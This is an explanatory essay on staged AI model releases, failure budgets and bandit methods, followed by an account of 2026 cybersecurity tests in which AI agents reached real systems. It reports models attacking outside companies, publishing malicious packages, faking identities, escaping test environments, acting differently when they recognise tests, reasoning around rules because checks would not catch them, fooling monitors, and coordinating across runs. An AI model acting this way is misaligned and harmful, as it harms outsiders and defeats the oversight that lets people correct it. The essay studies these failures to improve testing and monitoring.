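After four stages, the good model has 9 failures in 939 answers. Its true failure rate could plausibly be from 0.4% to 1.8%, so the company still can't rule out that it is somewhat worse than the old model. A model exactly as good as the old one will also use up the budget after about 2,000 answers, even though its users would have had just as many failures with the old model.

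Li and colleagues avoid this by counting only the new model's excess failures over the old model's against the budget. A new model that fails 2% of the time would use up 20 excess failures after about 2,000 answers, and one that fails 10% of the time after about 220. A model as good as the old one would use none on average. The drawback is that the company has to estimate the excess, since it normally doesn't know how the old version would have served the same user. With AI models, it can often find out by running the old model in shadow.

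### Controlling the chance of overspending

In Li and colleagues' method, the company sets a budget and the largest acceptable chance of exceeding it, then divides that chance among the stages. With ten stages and an overall limit of 5%, each stage may have about a 0.5% chance of using up the remaining budget. The company then uses a Bayesian model to find the largest group that meets this limit, up to half of the users. If no group is small enough, nobody gets the new version.

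The guarantee holds exactly if outcomes follow the assumed model, and approximately for many other kinds of outcome. In simulations with ten stages of 500 users, the method exceeded its budget about 1.2% of the time, below the 5% limit. It failed when the new version became worse at every stage, because it predicted each stage from the earlier ones. This could happen in an AI release if the first users ask easy questions and later users bring harder tasks.

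Li and colleagues also reconstructed a six-stage release at LinkedIn. The company's data scientists had chosen the group sizes without an explicit budget, but their schedule roughly matched one that saved most of the budget for later stages. Saving some budget is useful when engineers expect to fix problems along the way, because they can then release the improved version to more users.

Thompson sampling worked poorly here. Depending on how the researchers tuned it, it either started with too many users or expanded too slowly, and it didn't stay within the budget. This is unsurprising, because it is designed to give people the arm that seems better and has no rule limiting how much harm a mistake may do.

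Adaptive assignment is more useful earlier, when a company has many candidate versions. Zhang, Fiez and colleagues (2025) propose in *Multi-Metric Adaptive Experimental Design Under a Fixed Budget with Validation* that the company choose one candidate adaptively, then compare it with the current version in a test with a fixed split. The company deploys the candidate only if it does better on every measure, such as revenue and safety. The second test gives a reliable estimate of the difference between the two versions, which adaptive data alone often don't.

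### When successes refill the budget

*The Survival Bandit Problem* (Riou, Honda and Sugiyama, 2022) studies a gambler's version of the failure budget. A player starts with a budget of B units and repeatedly chooses an arm. In the main case, each choice adds one unit, removes one or leaves the budget unchanged. Play ends in *ruin* if the budget reaches zero.

Suppose an arm gains a unit with probability p and loses one with probability q. If p is larger than q, a player who always uses this arm is eventually ruined with probability

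(q/p)ᴮ

An arm that wins 60% of the time and loses 40% has a 13% chance of ruin when starting with a budget of 5, but only a 0.03% chance when starting with 20. If an arm is no more likely to win than to lose, ruin is certain in the long run.

The arm with the highest average isn't always the safest. Suppose arm 1 wins 50% of the time and loses 10%, while arm 2 wins 70% and loses 20%. Arm 2 earns more on average, 0.5 units per choice against 0.4. But arm 1 has five wins for every loss and arm 2 only 3.5, so arm 1 is less likely to lead to ruin. A player with a small budget should be cautious at first and look for the highest average later.

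Riou and colleagues do this by dividing the budget equally among the arms. The player may use an arm only while some of its share is left, and is ruined only if every share runs out. All rules of this kind have the same chance of ruin, which is the product of each arm's chance of using up its share. No other rule can lower the chance of ruin for some sets of arms without raising it for others.

A strict division can also make the player give up on a good arm after an unlucky start. The full method therefore divides the larger budget again once the player has built up a large enough surplus, which gives every arm another chance. This keeps the risk of ruin almost as low. If the player survives, the average gain over a long game approaches that of the best arm. Riou and colleagues also prove that no method can come close to the best possible result on every set of arms, because early losses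 can end the game before the player has learned which arm is good.

These guarantees require each arm's odds to stay fixed and at least one arm to have some chance of surviving forever. A plain count of failures breaks the second condition, because successes never refill the budget and every arm that sometimes fails will eventually exhaust it.

If each good answer cancelled a bad one, the rule would tolerate far too many failures for an AI release. Even a model that failed 40% of the time would almost never exhaust a budget of 20 failures. It would make more sense for each good answer to restore 1/99 of a failure, so that a model that fails 1% of the time breaks even on average. A model that fails 0.9% of the time would then have only about a 1.5% chance of ever exhausting the budget, while one that fails 1% of the time or more would eventually exhaust it. Riou and colleagues extend their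 results on ruin to fractional gains like this, but not the full guarantee about average gains.

This refill rule could also be dangerous. A model that had done well for months would build up a large surplus, and if an update then made it much worse, it could harm many people before the budget ran out. A company could prevent this by capping the surplus or starting a new budget with every version.

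### Raising a setting only after lower ones prove safe

Another approach limits the risk of each step instead of the total losses. In *Best Arm Identification with Safety Constraints*, Wang, Wagenmaker and Jamieson (2021) consider a scientist who wants to find the most effective of several drugs without giving anyone an unsafe dose. The scientist knows a safe starting dose for each drug but not the highest safe one.

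In the simplest version, both the benefit and the side effects are proportional to the dose. Suppose the average side effect must stay at or below 1, and the starting dose is 0.2. At this dose, the scientist measures an average side effect of 0.40, with a margin of error of 0.10. The true value could be as high as 0.50, or 2.5 per unit of dose, so the scientist can safely raise the dose to 1/2.5 = 0.4.

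At 0.4, the scientist takes four times as many measurements, which halves the margin of error, and finds an average of 0.80 ± 0.05. The side effect is now at most 2.125 per unit of dose, which allows a dose of 0.47. The true limit in this example is 0.5, and the dose approaches it from below. The scientist drops a drug once it is clear that even the highest dose that might be safe would help less than a dose of another drug already proven safe.

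With a chosen probability, such as 95%, the method both finds the best drug and never uses an unsafe dose. It needs more measurements than an ordinary search for the best arm because it also has to learn each drug's safety limit. In *Price of Safety in Linear Best Arm Identification*, Shang, Barlier and colleagues (2023) similarly found that their method needed extra observations for an initial phase at known safe levels.

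Wang and colleagues also have a version of their method for responses that are not proportional to the dose. It assumes that side effects always rise with the dose and never jump. To prove that one drug is worse than another, the scientist must be able to go slightly over the safety limit, because lower doses don't show how well the drug works at the limit. In simulations of drug responses, this version needed about half as many observations as an earlier method, SafeOpt, and neither used an unsafe dose.

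In a staged release, the dose could be the new model's share of traffic, and the side effect could be its average number of failures per day. The two are proportional if the failure rate stays the same as the share grows. The guarantee applies only to the average, so it would not cap the number of failures on any single day or over the whole release.

The dose could also be how much an AI agent may do without approval, such as the largest refund it may issue. The assumption of no sudden jumps is much less plausible here. An agent that handles $10 refunds well may attract determined fraudsters once it can issue $1,000 refunds. Giving the agent a new tool is a jump almost by definition, because it makes new kinds of mistakes possible.

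### Rare, severe failures

All these methods learn from failures or from something that varies with the risk. A severe failure may be so rare that a careful test never finds one. As in the earlier test of 59 answers, the upper limit is the failure rate at which a clean record would have only a 5% chance. After n clean cases, that limit is about

3/n

To show with 95% confidence that a model fails less than once in 10,000 cases, reviewers need about 30,000 cases without a failure. This is 3 times 10,000, where 3 is roughly the natural logarithm of 20. If they find one failure, they need about 47,000 cases in total to support the same claim.

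To have an 80% chance of 30,000 clean cases, a model's true failure rate must be about 1 in 134,000.

A case also counts as clean only if a reviewer would have noticed a failure in it. If reviewers miss two thirds of failures, as the physicians did with AI-drafted messages, the bound triples to 9/n, and the company needs 90,000 cases. Shadow running can generate that many answers quickly, but it doesn't speed up the review.

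Reviewing 30,000 cases at 100 a day takes 300 days, and a new model may arrive long before then. *Teams are moving to new models almost as fast as labs release* (Cawley, 2026) reports that AI models have a half-life of six weeks in data from the cloud company Vercel. Six weeks of 100 clean reviews a day would show only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 1,400. The reviews have to start again for each new version, because the old one's clean record doesn't apply to it.

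Some companies change models more slowly. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, found that 47% of survey respondents said their companies had replaced the model in a working AI system in the past year. Of these, 70% said the change took at least a few weeks of extra engineering. A company that keeps a model for a year could collect enough clean cases, but most of its users would have relied on the model by then.

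OpenAI says its simulated deployments can't be expected to measure behaviors rarer than about 1 in 200,000 messages. A failure that occurs once in ten million conversations has less than a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of one million. The company therefore still relies on experts who try to provoke severe failures. These experts can find failures that ordinary traffic would almost never produce, but their tests don't show how often those failures would happen in normal use.

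A staged release can prevent many severe failures after the first, but not the first itself. Suppose a model at full traffic gives a million answers a day, one in 10,000 answers is a severe failure, and rolling the model back takes two days after the first failure. During those two days, about 200 people would suffer a severe failure at full traffic, compared with about two at 1% of traffic.

### When the budget is zero

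If even one severe failure is unacceptable, the first one ends the study, so every earlier result is a success. Adaptive assignment then has no differences in outcome to adapt to. Play-the-winner, for example, switches arms only after a failure, so it would never switch.

Thompson sampling would still change the odds, but for no good reason. With a uniform prior, if model A has had a clean cases and model B has had b, the probability that A is safer is

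(a + 1) / (a + b + 2)

If A has handled 1,000 cases and B has handled 100, all without a failure, this is about 91%. A looks safer only because more people have used it, and the rule then sends still more people to A. The Michigan ECMO urn gives the same odds when every baby survives. The final split depends on luck, with a 20% chance that one model gets more than 90% of the cases.

A fixed split would give the company equal information about both models, but it would still expose users to a failure that the company has decided it can't accept. No number of cases without a failure would prove that the risk was zero. The company therefore has to rely on methods that don't depend on a severe failure reaching a user. It can have people approve risky answers before users see them, limit what the model can do, or run the model in shadow mode, without showing its answers to users.

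The company can also count less serious mistakes that tend to come before severe ones, such as a wrong dose that a pharmacist catches. These happen often enough for an adaptive rule to respond to them. But the rule protects people only as well as the minor mistakes predict severe ones, and the company can't check how well they do so without a record of severe failures from elsewhere.

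## Security tests of AI models that reached real systems in 2026

Shadow runs and translation contests let people study a model's mistakes without exposing users to them. Such tests are well worth running if failures during the test harm nobody and the model later behaves as it did in the test. Events in 2026 cast doubt on both assumptions.

The tests were *capture-the-flag* exercises, in which an AI agent tries to break into a practice network and retrieve hidden data. Testers want to know how much a model could help a real attacker, so they usually switch off the safeguards that would block such work.

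### Who the tests affected

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (July 30, 2026) describes three cases in which Claude models entered the real systems of outside organizations. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment and disclosed a fourth case, from January. In all four, the model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left a connection open.

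The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, gave its agents internet access on purpose. UK AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs with seven models in July. In 10 of them, an agent acted against real people or organizations. Nine of those 10 runs were among the 43 that used Claude Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The other run used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

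| Tester | Model | What it did | Outsiders affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Took control of an outside machine and collected passwords | The owner, and one person whose personal information it read |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 (four runs) | Attacked a real company whose name nearly matched the fictional target's | The company and its users, whose records it downloaded and altered |
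| Anthropic | Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious software package | 15 systems that installed it, and a security firm whose database it entered |
| Anthropic | Unreleased research model | Broke into outside accounts, then stopped once it recognized that they were real | The account holders |
| UK AISI | Claude Mythos 5 (most serious run) | Submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake identities to press for its approval | The project's maintainer and other users of the site |

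The damage seems to have been limited. Anthropic thinks all 15 systems belonged to security firms that install new packages to inspect them. The maintainer in the UK case refused the code, and UK AISI found no resulting harm. But UK AISI acknowledges that several cases came close to causing harm, and that no technical barrier would have prevented it if people had not been alert.

Other companies had similar incidents. OpenAI disclosed on July 21 that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) also mentions incidents with models from Meta and Google, including one in which Google's model entered three outside systems.

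### The price of a failed test

A patient in a trial has normally agreed to take part and may benefit from the treatment, but the software maintainer had not agreed to the test and did not benefit from it. If a test can hurt people in the maintainer's position, the decision to run it has to account for the expected harm to them as well as the staff time and computing.

Suppose a run in a sealed environment costs the tester 1 unit. A run with internet access costs the tester the same, but has a one in five chance of an action that costs outsiders 15 units, so its total expected cost is 1 + 15/5 = 4 units. If both kinds of run give equally noisy results, the square-root rule gives half as many runs with internet access as sealed runs. A tester who ignored the cost to outsiders would do equal numbers of each.

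An average penalty for failures may still permit harms that nobody should impose on strangers, so a failure budget makes sense too. Mythos 5 acted against outsiders in about one in five of its runs at UK AISI. If the testers had done the runs one at a time and stopped at the first such action, they would have stopped after about five runs on average and prevented eight of the nine harmful runs.

Such a budget works only if someone counts the failures as they occur. The agents' actions at UK AISI began on July 25. Staff noticed them on July 28, when general security monitoring picked up unusual traffic, and shut everything down within an hour. Anthropic found its January incident only in August, so a budget of one failure would not have protected anyone during those seven months.

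The easier solution is to make test failures harmless again. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) concludes that test environments must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. The institute now requires a specific justification for internet access and is adding monitoring that can block an action while a test is running. Anthropic believes proper isolation would have prevented all four of its incidents.

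The open tests revealed something important, since Anthropic's pre-release audits had given no warning of misbehavior this serious. Both organizations later reproduced the misbehavior in simulations that could not affect anyone, so the discovery did not require harming outsiders. But it seems that nobody built the right simulation until a real incident prompted them to. Before then, Anthropic had never tried an exercise that had no permitted solution and mixed signs of reality with signs of simulation.

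### What made the models stop

Both organizations replayed the incidents from intermediate points, with a simulator in place of the internet, and changed the information the model saw. If Mythos 5 had simply mistaken real systems for simulated ones, better evidence that the systems were real should have stopped it.

In replays, Anthropic added signs that the internet was real at the point where Mythos 5 was about to commit to publishing its package. The share of replays in which the model's output acknowledged that the internet was, or might be, real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it acted outside the exercise stayed at about 45%. A direct statement that the system was on the public internet stopped the original plan every time, although in 22% of replays the model looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

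Reminders quickly became less effective. The model stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the permitted targets came immediately before its next step, but 40% of the time when the same message came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent actions outweigh an instruction.

Opus 4.7 responded to different information. It had recognized that the company was real but assumed that the exercise included it. Further proof that the company was real made almost no difference, and the model still accessed the company's systems in about two thirds of replays. A notice that access was forbidden cut this to 23%, nearly all of it read-only, and a direct message from the operator cut it to zero.

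In the UK replays, Järviniemi and colleagues compared what models did with what they said. They added up to 16 clarifications to the notes from which Mythos 5 resumed its task, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the exercise. With about four clarifications, the model usually answered, when asked, that an attack would harm somebody and was out of bounds. Even with all 16, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. After the researchers added a section telling it not to attack, it continued in 3 of 25.

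Six of the seven models in that comparison often attacked in situations where, when questioned, they answered that an attack would hurt a real person. This gap between answers and behavior depends somewhat on how the question is worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, they found a clear gap for three models. Even so, a questionnaire seems to be a poor substitute for observing how a model behaves while it works.

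### When a model recognizes the test

Järviniemi and colleagues then built 100 simulated exercises and ran eight models through each one several times. The table shows how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and how often it wrote in its reasoning that the results it was getting were fabricated.

| Model | Tried to deliver malicious code | Said that results were fabricated |
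|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 60% | under 10% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | 89% |
| Opus 4.8 | 8% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | 24% |
| Opus 5 | 1% | under 10% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | under 10% |
| Opus 5.5 | 0% | under 10% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | under 10% |

Anthropic's newer models look far safer than Mythos 5, but they also noted much more often that they might be in a test of their alignment (whether they behave as intended). Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say how much of the improvement comes from better behavior rather than better recognition of tests.

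A model may behave worse than it would in real use if it decides the people around it are simulated, because it sees no victims, and better if it decides somebody is grading its conduct. In Anthropic's simulated exercises, every run with a severely harmful action included a statement that the surroundings, or at least the people in them, were fake.

More tests don't help with either problem. Suppose a model does something harmful in 5% of real tasks, but recognizes half of all tests and behaves perfectly in those. Testers will measure a rate of about 2.5%. After 100 tests, the margin of error is about 3 percentage points, so the true rate is still within it. After 10,000 tests, the margin is 0.3 points, and the testers can be very confident that the rate is between 2.2% and 2.8%, even though it is actually 5%.

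Discarding the tests that a model recognizes would fix this only if recognition were unrelated to temptation. The two are probably related, because an unusually convenient opportunity to misbehave suggests that somebody planted it. A model may also recognize a test without writing so in its reasoning. When researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the exercise was for, it identified a test of alignment 45% of the time, compared with 2% in its reasoning. The question may have prompted some of those answers.

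However, Mythos 5 sometimes attacked even when it could name a run's purpose. It attacked in 60% of all runs, and that figure could have been at most 55% if it had held back whenever it could name the purpose.

A model that mentions tests less often may still be able to spot them. Testers of two models from late 2025 found that a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 brought up the possibility of a test less often than Sonnet 4.5 did, but that both could tell tests from real use. In 2026, UK AISI checked whether models would continue an attempt at sabotage already under way. Mythos Preview did so 7% of the time and Opus 4.7 never did. The institute advised caution about such results, partly because models increasingly recognize evaluations.

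Bad behavior should also be taken seriously when a model's output describes the situation as a simulation, because outputs in the real incidents often did the same. According to Järviniemi and colleagues, OpenAI reported such statements in 0.76% of its internal use of AI agents, or about one task in 130. A model that behaves recklessly whenever it treats its situation as simulated will sometimes behave that way on real systems.

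The design of a test strongly affects its results, even apart from recognition. Mythos 5.1 did something severely harmful in 33% of runs in Anthropic's simulation, compared with 0.3% in the UK table. Anthropic counted more kinds of harm, including faking an identity, and used an automated tester that tried to provoke them. Mythos 5 ranked worst in both tests, so its poor ranking is more believable than either percentage. Neither figure predicts how often such harm occurs in ordinary use, where tasks are less provocative and safeguards are on. Anthropic's standard cyber safeguards would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth.

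### Patients change their behavior too

A skeptic might reply that none of this is special to AI, and that medicine has learned a lot from trials despite similar problems. Patients who know that researchers are watching may take their pills more carefully. Doctors who know which treatment a patient received may give extra care or judge the outcome more favorably.

Trials deal with this mainly through *blinding*, in which patients, and often doctors too, don't know who is getting which treatment. The usual method is to use a dummy pill that looks like the real one. Patients still know they are in a trial, but blinding keeps the effect of taking part about the same in every arm. If taking part raises recovery from 40% to 50% on one treatment and from 30% to 40% on the other, both rates are too high but the difference is still 10 points.

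This answer works less well for AI tests. A comparison of two models is fair only if both recognize the test equally often, but the newer Claude models recognized it much more often than Mythos 5 did. That resembles a trial in which patients in one arm have guessed their treatment. A company also usually wants to know how often a model will cause harm after release, which requires the test's effect on behavior to be close to zero, not just equal in both arms.

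Trialists sometimes check their blinding by asking patients to guess which treatment they received. Asking a model what a test was for similarly checks whether it recognized the test, and the UK results suggest that the blinding is failing. The best available remedy is to build tests out of real work, which OpenAI's simulated deployments partly do by replaying past conversations. Sealing a test environment and providing only a limited imitation of the internet makes the test safer for outsiders but can make it easier to recognize.

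When Anthropic asked Mythos 5 during replays whether its actions might do real harm, the model acknowledged the possibility 13% of the time. This rose to 27% when Anthropic told it that the answer was a private note that operators would not read. Anthropic describes the effect as small, but blinding is meant to prevent this kind of difference.

### A small inspection game

Game theorists study this kind of problem with *inspection games*, in which one side decides when to check and the other decides when to break the rules. Suppose an AI agent handles one task a day and could take a forbidden shortcut on any of them. The agent gains 1 point for a shortcut that nobody checks and loses 9 for one that a reviewer catches. Training that rewards some behavior and penalizes other behavior can make an agent act as if it cared about points, even if it doesn't.

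If the reviewer checks every tenth task and the pattern is obvious, shortcuts pay on the other nine. Now suppose the reviewer checks each task with probability p, and the agent can't tell which. A shortcut gains

(1 − p) × 1 − p × 9 = 1 − 10p

points on average. This is negative when p is above 10%. Checking 11% of tasks at random therefore makes every shortcut a losing bet, while checking 10% on a schedule deters only one in ten.

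The share of tasks that reviewers have to check depends on how good the checks are. If reviewers notice only a third of the shortcuts they look at, as the physicians did with errors in AI-drafted messages, they have to check more than 30% of tasks.

A company also benefits from committing to its checks in advance. Say a check costs the company 1 unit and prevents any harm from that task, while an unchecked shortcut costs it 20. If the agent stops taking shortcuts, the company will be tempted to save money by not checking, and the shortcuts will start again. In equilibrium, the company checks 10% of tasks and the agent takes shortcuts on 5%, which costs the company an average of 1 unit per task. If the company instead commits to checking 11% of tasks, the agent takes no shortcuts and the average cost falls to 0.11 units per task.

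Random timing doesn't help if the agent can recognize a check before it acts, because a recognizable check gives it the same warning as a scheduled inspection. Reviewing a random sample of real work afterward avoids this problem, since the task looks the same to the agent whether or not anyone reviews it later. But users may already have suffered the consequences by then, as in a staged release.

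Some evidence suggests that models reason about what a checker will look at. In a small share of Mythos 5's training episodes, about 2% by the end, Anthropic's classifier found the model arguing its way around a rule it had recognized. In 42% of those cases, the model argued that the tests wouldn't check. The rate did not rise during training, so Anthropic doubts that its training directly rewards this reasoning.

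### When an AI system chooses what to check

People can't read millions of transcripts, so companies increasingly use software to choose which ones to examine. In its search for further incidents, Anthropic first scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access. The scan picked out 9.2 million, or 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the four known incidents and nothing else as serious.

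In an earlier search in July, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find the transcripts that might involve internet access. The agent missed a set of them that included the January incident. Nobody noticed the omission from the search results, and staff found it in August while collecting files for an outside investigator. This is another case of one-sided feedback, but here an AI system decided what went unchecked.

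A random floor would reveal an allocator that often overlooks bad cases, but it can easily miss rare ones. Suppose people read 30,000 random transcripts from the 472 million that the first scan set aside and found no incidents. By the 3/n rule, as many as 1 in 10,000 of those set aside could still be bad, or about 47,000 transcripts.

The allocator may also make the same mistakes as the model it watches. Three judges that each miss 30% of bad cases would together miss only 2.7% if their errors were independent, but 30% if they all missed the same cases.

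The incidents offer some evidence that models share mistakes. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 bad arguments that models gave for treating the real maintainer as simulated. One was that his project contained instructions for an AI coding assistant, though many real programmers include them. Every model compared used some of these arguments. Mythos 5, Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 often favored the same ones, although Mythos 5 used them more. A newer model from the same company might therefore judge Mythos 5 more carefully but still make some of the same mistakes.

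One of Anthropic's monitors uses Opus 4.8 to look for sabotage and recklessness after the fact. In the incident with the malicious package, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because Mythos 5's written reasoning led it to conclude that everything was simulated. When Anthropic removed the reasoning and left only the messages, the actions and their results, the monitor flagged about 50%.

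Mythos 5 itself showed a similar pattern. When Anthropic showed fresh copies of the model each result from the incident separately, the copies judged 79% of the results to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly interpreted the evidence that way only about 1% of the time. The mistake seems to have come largely from the surrounding context, so even a copy of a model may judge its work fairly well if it sees the evidence without that context.

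Hiding the model's reasoning from the monitor isn't always better, though. In the research model's incident, the monitor succeeded only because the model had written that it was causing harm, and the actions alone raised no alarm. It would be safer to run the monitor both with and without the reasoning and have people review anything that either version flags.

Shared mistakes could affect the research on these incidents as well. Järviniemi and colleagues used Opus 5 to run their simulations and to grade the results, including its own. This probably matters little for visible acts, such as delivering malicious code, and more for judgments about what a model's reasoning meant. Anthropic also relied heavily on AI graders and could not check all their work by hand. It trusts comparisons between conditions more than absolute rates, which is sensible as long as the graders err equally in each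 condition.

An AI allocator also makes it harder to keep the checks unpredictable, especially if it is a copy of the model doing the work and can communicate with it. In the UK exercise, testers had set up the runs as separate, but one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with others, along with instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. A company that relies on random checks should select them with a program that neither the allocator nor the model doing the work can read or influence.
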